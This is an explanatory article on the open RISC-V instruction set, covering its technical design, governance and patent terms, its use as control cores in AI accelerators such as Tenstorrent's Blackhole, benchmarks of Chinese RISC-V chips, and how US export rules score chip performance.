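# RISC-V: the open instruction set in AI accelerators and in the US export-control debate

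## What RISC-V is and who governs it

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is a free, openly published instruction set architecture (ISA). An ISA defines the commands a processor can carry out and the pattern of ones and zeros that represents each. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began RISC-V in 2010, and RISC-V International, a membership body based in Switzerland, now maintains it. Designers use it in small embedded controllers and in AI accelerators, chips built mainly for the arithmetic of AI models. Chinese companies can use RISC-V on the same terms as American ones, which is why it has become part of the US debate over export controls.

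That debate is easier to follow with a clear distinction between an instruction set, a core and a chip. The instruction set is a written specification. A core is a circuit design that carries out the instruction set. A chip is the finished piece of silicon, which may hold many cores along with memory, external connections and circuits unrelated to RISC-V.

### One instruction, from the page to the silicon

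Take the command `add x5, x6, x7`. The names x5, x6 and x7 refer to registers, the small storage slots inside a core, of which RISC-V normally has 32. The command adds the numbers in x6 and x7 and puts the sum in x5. In a program's memory it is the 32-bit word 0x007302B3, and the encoding table that RISC-V International publishes divides that word into six fields:

| Bits | Field | Value | Meaning |
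|---|---|---|---|
| 31–25 | funct7 | 0000000 | with funct3, selects addition |
| 24–20 | rs2 | 00111 | second input: register 7 |
| 19–15 | rs1 | 00110 | first input: register 6 |
| 14–12 | funct3 | 000 | with funct7, selects addition |
| 11–7 | rd | 00101 | destination: register 5 |
| 6–0 | opcode | 0110011 | arithmetic on two registers |

Written in a row, the six values form the instruction word 007302B3 in hexadecimal. Changing one bit, so that funct7 reads 0100000, turns the addition into a subtraction. The standard defines the instruction's effect as precisely as its bits. Under RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*, if a sum is too large for the register, the core must keep the low bits, drop the rest and report no error.

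The standard does not specify how a circuit performs the addition. One designer may build a small, slow adder in which each bit waits for the carry from the bit before. Another may use far more transistors to work out the carries in parallel, and may run several instructions at once. Both cores will get the same result from 0x007302B3, and a program can tell them apart only by speed. According to RISC-V International's *Introduction* to the manual, the designers tried to keep details of the circuit out of the instruction set.

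The same text allows a RISC-V platform to mix RISC-V cores with other kinds of cores and with fixed-function accelerators. So an AI accelerator described as a "RISC-V chip" may use RISC-V only for a control core, a small processor that moves data and issues commands while other circuits do the arithmetic.

### A small base with many options

The 32-bit base has 40 instructions, none of them for multiplication. A designer who wants a multiply instruction can add M, one of the optional groups of instructions called extensions. In the example above, setting funct7 to 0000001 then turns the addition into a multiplication. On a core without M, software has to multiply using a series of shifts and additions. RISC-V International notes that the base can emulate almost any extension in software, except for the atomic instructions, which let several cores update the same memory safely and need their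 own hardware.

Standard extensions are those that RISC-V International has approved. The vector extension, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, is the most relevant to AI, and there are proposals for a matrix extension that would multiply whole blocks of numbers. Designers can also write their own extensions. The encoding table has 32 major opcodes, and RISC-V International promises to keep future standard extensions out of four of them, labeled custom-0 to custom-3. A company can put a secret instruction for its own accelerator in one of these opcodes and remain within the standard.

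Even specialists sometimes mislabel standard extensions as "custom". *RISC-V and Machine Learning*, a 2026 survey by Keshri, Singh and colleagues, lists Zicsr, Zifencei and Zfh in its table of custom extensions, although the official manual calls all three standard. The distinction matters because anyone may implement a standard extension, and compilers can support it for every maker's cores. A custom extension may be proprietary, and two companies can give the same custom instruction encoding different meanings.

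Because extensions are optional, a program that contains the multiply instruction may not run on a core without M, and dozens of extensions can be combined in thousands of ways. RISC-V International addresses this with profiles, which are named bundles of extensions that programmers can assume are present. The main one is RVA23, for 64-bit processors that run full operating systems. In RISC-V International's *RISC-V Announces Ratification of the RVA23 Profile Standard* (2024), a Google engineering director described it as the baseline for Android on RISC-V. The general-purpose bundle known as G already provided a shared minimum, but according to Electronic Design's *RISC-V RVA23*, it is too small for an operating system that must run unchanged on different makers' chips.

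RVA23 makes the vector extension mandatory, whereas the previous profile, RVA22, left it optional. It also gives designers less freedom. RISC-V International's *RVA23 Profiles* requires, for example, that a processor's cache handle memory in blocks of exactly 64 bytes, the kind of circuit detail that the base instruction set was meant to leave open. Designers can still add custom instructions. Andes Technology, a supplier of processor designs, follows RVA23 in its AX66 and lets customers add their own. Profiles are also voluntary. A company that writes all the software for a core itself, as is common in embedded products, has little reason to care whether someone else's operating system would run on it.

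### Berkeley, and the argument against licences

Krste Asanović, a Berkeley professor, started RISC-V in May 2010 with two graduate students, Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman, in a laboratory that David Patterson directed. Patterson had led Berkeley's earlier work on "reduced instruction set computers", processors with few, simple commands, and the V marks the fifth generation. The group needed an instruction set for research and teaching. According to slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, the designers rejected x86, the instruction set of most PCs, because it was too complex and legally unavailable to them. Arm, the instruction set of most phones, had similar problems and no 64-bit version at the time. The group planned a three-month summer project, but published the first specification in May 2011 and did not freeze the base instruction set until 2014.

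Accounts of who funded RISC-V differ. Reuters' *US-based chip tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, from November 2019, describes the technology as "developed with Pentagon support". RISC-V International credits Intel and Microsoft, which gave the Berkeley laboratory $10 million over five years, along with other companies and the State of California. It says the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for some early processor designs through a photonics project, and later for much of the follow-on research, but never for the instruction set. RISC-V International has an interest in making that distinction. Still, the two accounts are compatible, since Pentagon money helped build RISC-V processors but did not pay for the specification they follow.

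In August 2014, Asanović and Patterson (2014) made the case for giving the specification away in *Instruction Sets Should Be Free*. They argued that the computer industry had benefited from open interfaces such as the internet's TCP/IP, and that there was no good technical reason for the instruction set to be an exception. They also rejected the possible excuses for keeping it proprietary. The owner's investment in software cannot justify the fee, because outsiders write most of the software for a popular instruction set. Plenty of people can design one, and open bodies already check compatibility for standards like Ethernet. Private ownership does not guarantee a long life either, since the Alpha and VAX instruction sets did not outlast their owner, DEC.

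According to Asanović and Patterson, patents on the "quirks" of instruction sets kept them closed. They wrote that an Arm licence cost $1 million to $10 million and took 6 to 24 months to negotiate, which shut out universities and makers of small batches. The usual licence covered only the use of Arm's own cores, while about 15 big companies had the right to design new ones. These figures are from 2014 and come from two people promoting an alternative, but the important point is that Arm sells permission to use the instruction set separately from permission to design a core. x86 is even more closed. Intel and AMD hold the rights and mostly sell finished processors, so another company that wants to design its own x86 core usually can't buy a licence.

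They also compared Berkeley's Rocket, a 64-bit RISC-V core, with Arm's 32-bit Cortex-A5 on the same manufacturing process. Rocket took up 0.14 square millimetres without caches, against 0.27 for the Cortex-A5, and did slightly more work per clock cycle. This is weak evidence about the instruction sets themselves, because a different pair of cores could have given the opposite result. RISC-V International writes that worldwide interest in RISC-V is "not because it is a great new chip ...", and that the underlying ideas go back at least 40 years.

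Arm answered with a paper that RISC-V International lists as *The Case for Licensed Instruction Sets*. The hard question for the Berkeley side is compatibility, because an open standard that sets aside room for private instructions cannot forbid incompatible versions the way a single owner can. Profiles are the best available answer, but they depend on manufacturers finding it worthwhile to comply.

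### What "open" covers

Anyone, whether or not they are a member of RISC-V International, may build and sell a processor that implements the published standard without paying a royalty. This covers the base and every extension the organization has approved. RISC-V International says that a company that designs a RISC-V core may keep its source code "completely closed". Custom extensions may also be proprietary. The organization also states that "The RISC-V ISA alone is not an implementation", and it distributes no cores. Someone who wants a core must design it, download an open design or license a commercial one, which can cost money just as an Arm core does. A free specification also does not provide access to a chip factory or to the software that engineers use to lay out a chip.

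Patents need more care. The Berkeley group filed none on RISC-V, but companies have contributed to the standard since then and may hold patents on what they contributed. RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026) deal with this by obliging each contributing member to license, free of charge, any patent that an implementer of its contribution could not reasonably avoid infringing. The licence has edges:

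- It protects only compliant products, and a processor counts as compliant only if it fully implements at least one base specification.
- It leaves out "enabling technologies", so a patent on a clever way to build a fast adder stays with its owner.
- A non-member who sues a member for patent infringement over a compliant product loses it.

The regulations also disclaim any warranty against infringement, so "royalty-free" means only that the people who wrote the standard will not charge for it. An outsider could still hold a relevant patent.

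The name "RISC-V" and its logo are trademarks. A company may build a processor that alters the standard outside the space set aside for custom instructions, but it may not call the result RISC-V.

### RISC-V International

The standard's first formal governing body was the RISC-V Foundation, which 36 founding members launched in the United States in 2015. Its successor, RISC-V International, is a non-profit association under Swiss law and had more than 4,500 members in 70 countries by October 2024. Individuals, universities and other non-profit organisations join for free. Companies pay $5,000 to $35,000 a year as strategic members, depending on headcount, or at least $100,000 a year as premier members.

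Each member that pays at least $250,000 appoints one director to RISC-V International's board. The other paying members elect three directors, and the free members elect two. In November 2026, the organisation listed 22 directors, 17 of them in appointed seats. A Qualcomm vice president chairs the board. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the accelerator maker Tenstorrent have seats. Huawei, Phytium and several other Chinese organisations also have seats, and their influence is disputed in Washington. Four fifths of the directors can change the internal regulations, including the patent policy, without the members' approval.

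New specifications take a slower route. Only members may draft them, though their contributions are not normally confidential. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* describes the steps. A working group plans and writes the text, and members get two weeks to review it once it is stable. The group then freezes the text, after which only critical problems justify a change, and an architecture committee decides whether it is ready. Anyone may comment for 30 days. The Technical Steering Committee, on which every premier member may have a representative, then votes on whether to send the text to the board, and the board's approval makes it version 1.0. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* shows that the committee's vote to freeze a specification for server platforms closed on 4 February 2026, and its vote to send the text to the board closed about two months later, on 7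 April.

The foundation raised the idea of moving to Switzerland at its December 2018 summit and incorporated the new association there in March 2020. RISC-V International says that members around the world wanted to know they would keep access to the standard before investing in it for decades, and that the move had "the effect of calming concerns of political disruption". It adds that it was not reacting to any one country or event, that the United States had placed no export restrictions on RISC-V, and that the move did not circumvent any.

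The remark about no one country is hard to take at face value. Calista Redmond, then chief executive, had told Reuters that people around the world would feel much easier about RISC-V if its foundation were legally based outside the United States, because they were worried about American trade policy. But the rest of the explanation holds up, and it also shows how little the move changed for existing users. The organisation that decides on the next version moved, but nobody's access to the published specifications depended on its address, because their licences already worked the same way in every country.

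RISC-V International has since sought a more official standing. In October 2025 the joint information-technology committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, accepted it as a submitter of specifications, according to *RISC-V Takes First Step Toward International Standardization* by Gallo (2025), RISC-V International's current chief executive. The next step is to propose the instruction set itself as an ISO standard, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026).

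## What RISC-V does inside an AI accelerator

An AI system can use RISC-V for three jobs. It can use RISC-V control cores to control an accelerator, and it can do arithmetic with the vector extension or, perhaps later, a matrix extension. It can also use RISC-V for the host, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerator.

Blackhole, the current AI chip from the start-up Tenstorrent, uses RISC-V for control and for some arithmetic. On the cards now on sale, it has 120 Tensix cores, each with five tiny RISC-V control cores, or 600 in total. Tenstorrent's *Blackhole™ PCIe Cards* also lists 16 much larger RISC-V cores, the X280 design from SiFive, a company that licenses cores to chipmakers. The X280 implements the vector extension and can calculate with 64-bit numbers, which the Tensix cores cannot.

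The same cards need an x86 processor as their host. Tenstorrent has a RISC-V core for that job, Ascalon, and other companies have been able to license it since December 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. But a licensee still has to turn the core into a chip. Arshad and Brown (2026) write in *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator* that RISC-V is not yet mature enough for supercomputers that use it for all their main processors. They expect RISC-V add-in cards for ordinary x86 and Arm machines to come first.

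SiFive has a commercial interest in using RISC-V cores to control AI accelerators, but its argument for doing so is reasonable. Jon Peddie Research's *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer* (2026) explains that the alternatives are a fixed circuit, which engineers cannot easily change when AI algorithms change, and the host processor, which adds delay and is needed for other work. A small programmable core next to the arithmetic units avoids both problems. If it has a vector unit, it can also handle tasks such as converting number formats.

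Jon Peddie Research says that Google's data centres already use SiFive's X200 series, which includes the X280, as an "AI compute host". Its article does not name the Google chip or describe how much of the work the SiFive cores do, and it is mainly an account of SiFive's marketing. Tenstorrent's published designs are much better evidence of what RISC-V does in a real product.

### Multiplying two blocks in a Tensix core

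Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, and Tenstorrent's hardware does this in blocks of 32 by 32 numbers. Suppose a program has to multiply two such blocks, A and B, made up of 16-bit numbers, so that each takes up 2,048 bytes. Each Tensix core has about 1.5 MB of its own memory, the five "baby" RISC-V cores, and a separate co-processor for the arithmetic. Almerol, Boella and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Performance and Porting Strategies for Gravitational N-Body Simulations*, describe which core does what:

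1. One baby core reserves space in the Tensix core's memory and fetches A and B from the card's main memory over an on-chip network.
2. A second core commands a circuit called the unpacker, which copies the blocks into two sets of registers.
3. A third core commands the matrix unit, which multiplies the blocks and puts the result in another set of registers.
4. A fourth core commands the packer, which copies the result back into the Tensix core's memory.
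5. The last core sends the result out to main memory.

All five can work at once on different blocks, as on an assembly line. Queues in the Tensix core's memory keep them in step by making each stage wait until the one before it has delivered a block.

Each of the 1,024 numbers in the result is the sum of 32 products, so the matrix unit does 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 multiply-adds. Arshad and Brown put the matrix unit's limit on Wormhole, the generation before Blackhole, at 4.096 trillion operations per second at 1 GHz, or 4,096 per clock cycle. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the block takes at least 16 cycles, and several times that at higher precision. A baby core starts at most one instruction per cycle. Even if it could do a whole multiply-add in one instruction, it would need 32,768 cycles, up to about 2,000 times as long. The numbers never pass through the three baby cores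 that drive the co-processor, because that would also be too slow.

The commands in steps 2 to 4 belong to Tenstorrent's own instruction set for the co-processor, not to RISC-V. *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (Brown and Arshad, 2026) describes how a baby core can pass them on, either by writing to special memory addresses with ordinary RISC-V store instructions or by using a custom extension called .ttinsn. Tenstorrent publishes documentation for these mechanisms and instructions, which Brown and Arshad used, along with open-source code and measurements on real cards, to build a working simulator of the chip. Although the instructions are published, they are not part of the RISC-V standard, so a program written for the Tensix co-processor will not run on another company's RISC-V chip.

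The phrase "RISC-V accelerator" accurately describes how Tenstorrent's chips are controlled, but it is misleading about how they calculate. Tenstorrent could replace the baby cores with small cores that use a different instruction set, rewrite its low-level software, and keep the matrix unit that provides the speed. RISC-V makes control cheaper and easier to customise, because a company can put hundreds of small cores on a chip and add a private instruction without paying anyone for the instruction set. The processor that manages the Blackhole chip as a whole is an ARC, which has its own instruction set, so not all of the chip's control work uses RISC-V.

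### Proposals for a standard matrix extension

A standard matrix extension would bring block multiplication into RISC-V itself. The RISC-V core would execute the multiply instruction, and the same program could run on chips from different makers. There are three main proposals: the Integrated Matrix Extension (IME), the Vector-Matrix Extension (VME) and the Attached Matrix Extension (AME). Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTEv2*, compare them with matrix instructions that other companies already sell:

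| Proposal | Where the core keeps the blocks | Closest existing design | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| IME | inputs and results in the vector registers | IBM's MMA | little new storage, but small blocks |
| VME | inputs in the vector registers, results in dedicated registers | Arm's SME | larger matrix units, but matrix and vector instructions compete for registers |
| AME | separate block registers with their own path to memory | Intel's AMX | larger blocks, but more hardware to add |

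The vector extension has 32 registers. On Spatz, an open-source research processor described in *VMXDOTP* (2026), each register is 512 bits wide, so together they hold 2,048 bytes, just enough for one of the two input blocks in the example. Under IME, a program on a core like that would have to cut A and B into smaller pieces and load some of them more than once. AME avoids this by adding new registers for blocks. *AME-PIM* (2026) describes a version of AME published by T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design business. In that version, a program sets the dimensions of the blocks as it runs, so it can handle the odd-sized pieces at the edge of a matrix, and separate instructions move blocks between memory and the block registers.

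In April 2026, Ye and colleagues still described all three matrix extensions as proposals. The ratified extensions Keshri and colleagues described in September covered vector operations but included no matrix extension. Until RISC-V International approves one, a chipmaker that wants matrix instructions has to use custom ones. The vector extension also has gaps for AI. Spatz, for example, needs a custom extension to fully support 8-bit floating-point numbers.

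Ye and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences think that all three proposals tie the matrix unit too closely to the core. In their design, the core sends one command for a whole multiplication and carries on with other work while a separate unit fetches the data and calculates. A Tensix core has a similar arrangement. They added their unit to four open-source RISC-V cores, which took between 254 and 512 lines of changes per core. In simulation, one version ran a small Llama 3 model 2.31 times as fast as an Intel Xeon with similar peak speed and memory bandwidth per core. Comparing a simulated design with a finished chip favours the simulation, but the small amount of integration work is an advantage of the design.

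### What researchers have measured

*Assessing Tenstorrent's RISC-V MatMul Acceleration Capabilities* (Pizzini Cavagna, Cesarini and Bartolini, 2025) reports tests of matrix multiplication by researchers at the University of Bologna and the computing centre Cineca. They used the Grayskull e75, a small card from Tenstorrent's generation before Wormhole, with a rated peak of 55 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second). The tests multiplied square matrices with 256 to 4,096 numbers on a side. The card reached at most 79.36% of its rated peak, with matrices of 2,048 on a side, the largest tested that fit in the Tensix cores' own memory. Its best energy efficiency was 1.55 TFLOPS per watt.

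Two Nvidia data-centre chips, the V100 and the A100, were faster than the e75 at every size. This is unsurprising, since their peaks are 112 and 312 TFLOPS and the e75 was Tenstorrent's cheapest card. The e75 beat an Intel server processor that also has matrix instructions. It was more energy-efficient than the A100 at reduced precision, but not at the highest precision setting. The comparison probably overstates the e75's relative efficiency because, according to Arshad and Brown, Tenstorrent's power tool reports only the draw of the chip's core, while Nvidia's also counts the memory. The results also exclude the time needed to copy the matrices onto the card, which took 62% of a typical run once the software had compiled.

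Arshad and Brown, at the University of Edinburgh, fell far short of such results when they first adapted the most time-consuming part of Nekbone, a test program based on fluid-simulation software, to a Wormhole card with 128 Tensix cores. Nekbone divides space into elements and multiplies many small matrices for each one, so it should suit the matrix units. But with 800 elements, the first version ran at 2.90 GFLOPS (billion operations per second), about half the speed of a single Intel Xeon core. It ran barely faster on 128 Tensix cores than on one.

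The bottleneck was a step that reorders the data partway through the calculation. The first version sent the data back to the host for this, and with 100,000 elements the stage that included it took 13.06 of the 13.11 seconds. Tidying up the work on the host doubled the speed. A third version kept the data on the card and used the matrix unit's transpose function, which made the program 40 times as fast as the original:

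| Elements | First version | Faster reordering on host | Reordering on card | 24-core Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2.90 | 5.54 | 5.59 | 159.36 |
| 10,000 | 5.81 | 11.96 | 91.81 | 161.04 |
| 100,000 | 6.02 | 13.69 | 242.97 | 161.93 |

*Speeds in GFLOPS. The Wormhole used 16-bit numbers and the Xeon 32-bit.*

On the largest problem, the Wormhole was 1.5 times as fast as the Xeon, and its reported power draw was 21 watts, against the Xeon's 141. The comparison favors the Wormhole, though, because its 16-bit numbers take less work and give less precise answers. An Nvidia V100 reached 408 GFLOPS with only 800 elements, while the Wormhole never exceeded 6 GFLOPS at that size. The Wormhole's 243 GFLOPS is less than 0.2% of the 131 TFLOPS that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues give as the card's peak, so nearly all of the matrix units' capacity went unused.

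The small control cores, called baby cores, can limit performance. Piarulli (2026), in *Stencil Computations on Tenstorrent Wormhole*, tested a program that repeatedly replaces each point on a grid with the average of its four neighbours. The baby cores are too slow at picking out the neighbours, so the host did that, and data had to move between host and card on every round. An ordinary processor working alone finished about three times as fast. The Wormhole's calculations were competitive, but in one test they took only 124 of 1,376 milliseconds. Gravity simulations suit the hardware better because they do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch. Almerol and colleagues report that theirs ran more than twice as fast on a Wormhole as on an x86 processor, with about twice the energy efficiency.

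### Blackhole's speed and its software

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives Tenstorrent's Blackhole a rated speed of 745 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, using 140 Tensix cores. Tenstorrent now lists a lower speed, 664 TFLOPS, and 120 cores for all three Blackhole models on sale. In May 2025, it listed its p150 cards at 774 TFLOPS and 140 cores.

The number of cores and the clock speed explain all three figures. If each matrix unit does 4,096 operations per cycle at 1.35 GHz, 120 units give 664 TFLOPS and 140 give 774. The survey's 745 matches 140 units at 1.3 GHz. Chipmakers often switch off some units so they can sell chips with small defects, and the Blackhole that Brown and Arshad used also had 120 working cores. The matrix units account for all of the rated speed in this calculation, so the RISC-V cores contribute nothing to it.

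According to Patel and Singh, Tenstorrent's main constraint is its software. In early 2026, much of the tested support for AI models was still for the older Wormhole cards. Tenstorrent had no version of FlashAttention-3, a fast routine for a central step in language models, and no production-ready equivalent of vLLM, a program that serves many users at once by continually regrouping their requests. AMD has had similar trouble. Its MI300X chip is rated at 1,307 TFLOPS but reached only about 620 in one independent test. The Edinburgh results are consistent with Patel and Singh's view, since new software made the same card 40 times as fast.

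Serving software for Blackhole has improved since then. *Libtt* (2026), published in November, describes a compiler and runtime for Tenstorrent chips and gives results with SGLang, a serving program comparable to vLLM. On a workstation with an AMD host processor, the language model Qwen3-8B produced 47 tokens (word fragments) per second on one Blackhole chip and 124 on four. The single-chip result is close to the hardware limit of about 60 tokens per second. The chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights, more than 8 GB, to produce each token, and a p150 card can read 512 GB per second. These tests handled one request at a time, so they do not measure how well Blackhole would serve hundreds of users, which is where Patel and Singh saw the gap.

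### Tenstorrent's business

Tenstorrent sells hardware ranging from a $999 card to a cluster that Sacra prices at $440,000. The $999 card reads its memory at 448 GB per second. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, reads memory more than seven times as fast, but Patel and Singh estimate its price at $25,000 to $30,000. The Tenstorrent card therefore offers more memory speed per dollar, which matters because memory speed usually limits how fast a language model can answer one user. But large models need many linked chips, and the $999 card has no ports to link it to others.

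Tenstorrent's Galaxy server is for larger customers. Ward-Foxton (2026) reports in *Tenstorrent Unveils Next-Gen Servers for Fast Tokens, No Disaggregation Needed* that the latest version has 32 Blackhole chips and a rated speed of 23,000 TFLOPS. The same chips process the prompt and generate the answer, while much of the industry is moving towards separate hardware for each. Wheatley (2026) describes Galaxy servers in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B* as Tenstorrent's best-selling product, and says that the trading firm Virtu Financial runs AI trading agents on them and the data-centre company Equinix offers them to its own customers.

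Tenstorrent also licenses its Tensix and Ascalon designs to companies that make their own chips, including Samsung and LG.

On 19 October 2026 Tenstorrent (2026) announced that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion, up from about $2.6 billion in December 2024, when it raised $700 million (Fortune, 2024). Dina (2026) reports that the company had discussed a sale with Intel and Qualcomm earlier in the year. Tenstorrent's chief executive, Jim Keller, said it chose to raise money instead, and called a May demonstration of DeepSeek's models on Galaxy servers a turning point. Virtu, Samsung and LG are investors as well as customers, so the customer list is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Tenstorrent plans to spend the new money on deploying Galaxy servers in large numbers and developing the designs it licenses.

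## Chinese RISC-V chips and the export controls that already apply

Most well-known Chinese RISC-V chips are general-purpose processors. They run AI models slowly and compete more with server chips from Intel and Arm's licensees than with Tenstorrent's Blackhole. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence based on their speed and who will receive them, regardless of their instruction set.

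### The main Chinese designs

Alibaba's T-Head designs the XuanTie family of RISC-V cores, and other companies build chips around them. Allwinner uses a small XuanTie core in its D1, a chip for embedded devices. Sophgo uses the much larger C920v2 in the Sophon SG2044, a 64-core server processor.

*Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (Brown, 2025) explains that the SG2044 fixed two weaknesses of its predecessor, the SG2042 of 2023. The SG2042's cores followed a draft of the vector extension that standard compilers do not support, so programmers needed a special version of the compiler to use the extension. The SG2044 follows the approved version, and it has 32 memory channels instead of four. With all 64 cores in use, it was 4.91 times as fast as the SG2042 at sorting integers, a test that depends heavily on memory, but only 1.52 times as fast at a test that is nearly all calculation.

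SpacemiT's K3 chip, from April 2026, has eight X100 RISC-V cores for general work and eight A100 RISC-V cores meant for AI, whose vector registers are four times as wide. The A100 core is unrelated to Nvidia's A100 chip. The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the development of XiangShan, a RISC-V core design that it publishes as open source. Anyone may use the design and try to have a chip made from it.

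China's leading AI accelerators don't use RISC-V for their arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend chips use the company's own Da Vinci matrix units, and the original Ascend 910 used Arm cores for control. Cambricon has its own instruction set for neural networks. Alibaba has published much less about its data-centre accelerator, so outsiders cannot tell whether small RISC-V cores control it. Knowing this would tell them little about the chip's speed. Nvidia announced in 2024 that it uses RISC-V management cores in all its graphics chips, according to Brown, and estimated that it had shipped more than a billion RISC-V cores that year.

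The Chinese government's support for RISC-V is most visible in research at the Academy, which is a state body. In March 2025 Reuters reported that eight government bodies were drafting China's first national guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V, and might publish it that month. The report relied on unnamed sources describing a draft, so it does not show that the government issued the guidance or ordered anyone to buy RISC-V chips.

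### How fast the chips are

The broadest tests come from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *Great Expectations*, compared the SG2044, the K3, SpacemiT's older K1 and the large SiFive cores on Blackhole with Grace, Nvidia's Arm-based server processor. They first measured each core's top speed with long chains of multiply-add instructions, then ran matrix multiplication and standard supercomputing tests.

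The SG2044 was the fastest RISC-V chip at matrix multiplication. It reached 559.6 GFLOPS with 64-bit numbers and 1,369.8 with 32-bit numbers, about 42% and 51% of its theoretical peaks. The X100 cores in SpacemiT's K3 reached 75.8% of their 64-bit peak and 81.6% of their 32-bit peak, and its A100 cores reached 80% and 66%. But the K3 is a much smaller chip. Its eight X100 cores have a 64-bit peak of 140.8 GFLOPS, so they reached only about 107, less than a fifth of the SG2044's result.

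The SG2044's efficiency is low partly because its cores slow down when a program mixes arithmetic with loading data. On multiply-adds alone, the cores reached their full speed. With one load instruction for every multiply-add, they fell to a quarter of that speed, while Grace's cores kept 62% of theirs. With one load for every four multiply-adds, the SG2044 reached 83%. SpacemiT's A100 slowed the most, to 7% in the one-to-one test. Matrix multiplication can reuse each number many times after loading it, so this weakness slows it less than it slows most programs.

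Grace was faster than every RISC-V chip in absolute terms. On Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, a single Grace core reached 46.37 GFLOPS and a single SG2044 core reached 5.48. With all 64 cores running, the SG2044 multiplied matrices at 417 GFLOPS, but it spent 54% of its time preparing a strip of the matrix before each round of multiplication. Grace reached about 1,084 GFLOPS on the whole test with only 24 threads. It was also three to five times as fast as the RISC-V cores at Fourier transforms.

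The K3 results need some caution because Nassyr and colleagues used a test version of the chip through a cloud service before it went on sale. They also ran a multiplication routine they had originally tuned for SpacemiT's older X60 core, though they adjusted its block sizes for each chip. This could have favoured SpacemiT, but the same routine outperformed SiFive's own version on SiFive's cores for large matrices.

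None of these tests ran a language model, but Poveda Rodrigo, Ahmdi and colleagues in Turin and Zurich had done so on the older SG2042 in early 2025. In *V-SEEK* (2025), they adapted llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary processors, and stored the models' weights as 4-bit numbers. They wrote a new routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector, tried different compilers, and stopped the operating system from moving data between the chip's four memory regions. A version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion parameters then produced 4.32 tokens per second, and one with 14 billion produced 2.29, up to three times as fast as before.

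That is usable for one person willing to wait. A single Blackhole chip produced 47 tokens per second with a different model of about the same size, even though it read roughly twice as many bytes per token. The SG2044 should be faster than the SG2042 at this work because it has more than three times the memory bandwidth, but it would still be much slower than Blackhole.

### How the United States scores a chip

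BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-adds, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically do per second. Since each multiply-add counts as two operations, an exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised TOPS or TFLOPS by the length of the numbers in bits. The exporter adds up all the processing units on the chip, ignores any speed gained by skipping zeros, and uses the number format that gives the highest TPP. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest control, which BIS calls 3A090.a.

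The SG2044 has 64 cores running at 2.6 GHz, and each core can do 32 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, for a total of 5.3 TFLOPS and a TPP of about 85. The TPP is the same for 64-bit numbers, which are four times as long but are processed at a quarter of the rate. It would take 57 SG2044s to reach the threshold.

Blackhole is above the 4,800 threshold on both its original and current specifications. The original figure of 745 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, which also appears in *Inside the Tenstorrent Chips*, gives 745 × 8 = 5,960, and Tenstorrent's current figure of 664 gives 5,312. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's Tenstorrent is downgrading Blackhole p150 cards* reports that the specification fell because Tenstorrent used a firmware update to switch off 20 of the 140 Tensix cores on its p150 cards, including cards that customers already owned.

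| Chip | Instruction set | Peak, TFLOPS | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpacemiT K3 | RISC-V | 1.5 | 16 | 24 |
| Sophgo SG2044 | RISC-V | 5.3 | 16 | 85 |
| Nvidia Grace | Arm | 14.3 | 16 | 229 |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole | RISC-V for control, Tenstorrent's own for matrix arithmetic | 664 | 8 | 5,312 |

*The first three peaks combine core counts and clock speeds with the operations per cycle that Nassyr and colleagues measured. They cover vector instructions only, so any separate matrix hardware would raise the score.*

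A second test stops companies from avoiding the threshold by making smaller chips and selling more of them. It uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 meets the density test at 300 square millimetres, where its density is 6.7, but meets neither test at 800 square millimetres, where it is 2.5. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some chips that fall short of the strictest control. The SG2044's TPP is below 1,600, so the density test doesn't apply to it.

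General-purpose processors can exceed these thresholds too. *A Growing Yard*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeons might need an expedited one. Designers had been making such processors better at AI work. RISC-V processors could reach the thresholds in the same way if a matrix extension is widely adopted. The 64-core SG2044 would score about 5,450 if each core had a matrix unit that ran at 2.6 GHz and matched Tenstorrent's 4,096 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers.

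Tenstorrent gives no export classification for Blackhole in its specifications or in its *Enterprise Product Terms of Sale*, updated in October 2026, which require buyers to obey American, Canadian and other export laws. The classification here is therefore inferred from the published speed. Chips above 4,800 may qualify for an exception if they are not designed or marketed for data centres, and Tenstorrent does sell two of its three Blackhole cards for desktop workstations. But it sells the third for rack-mounted servers and uses the chip in its Galaxy servers, so it would have trouble arguing that the chip is not for data centres.

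### Getting a licence in 2026

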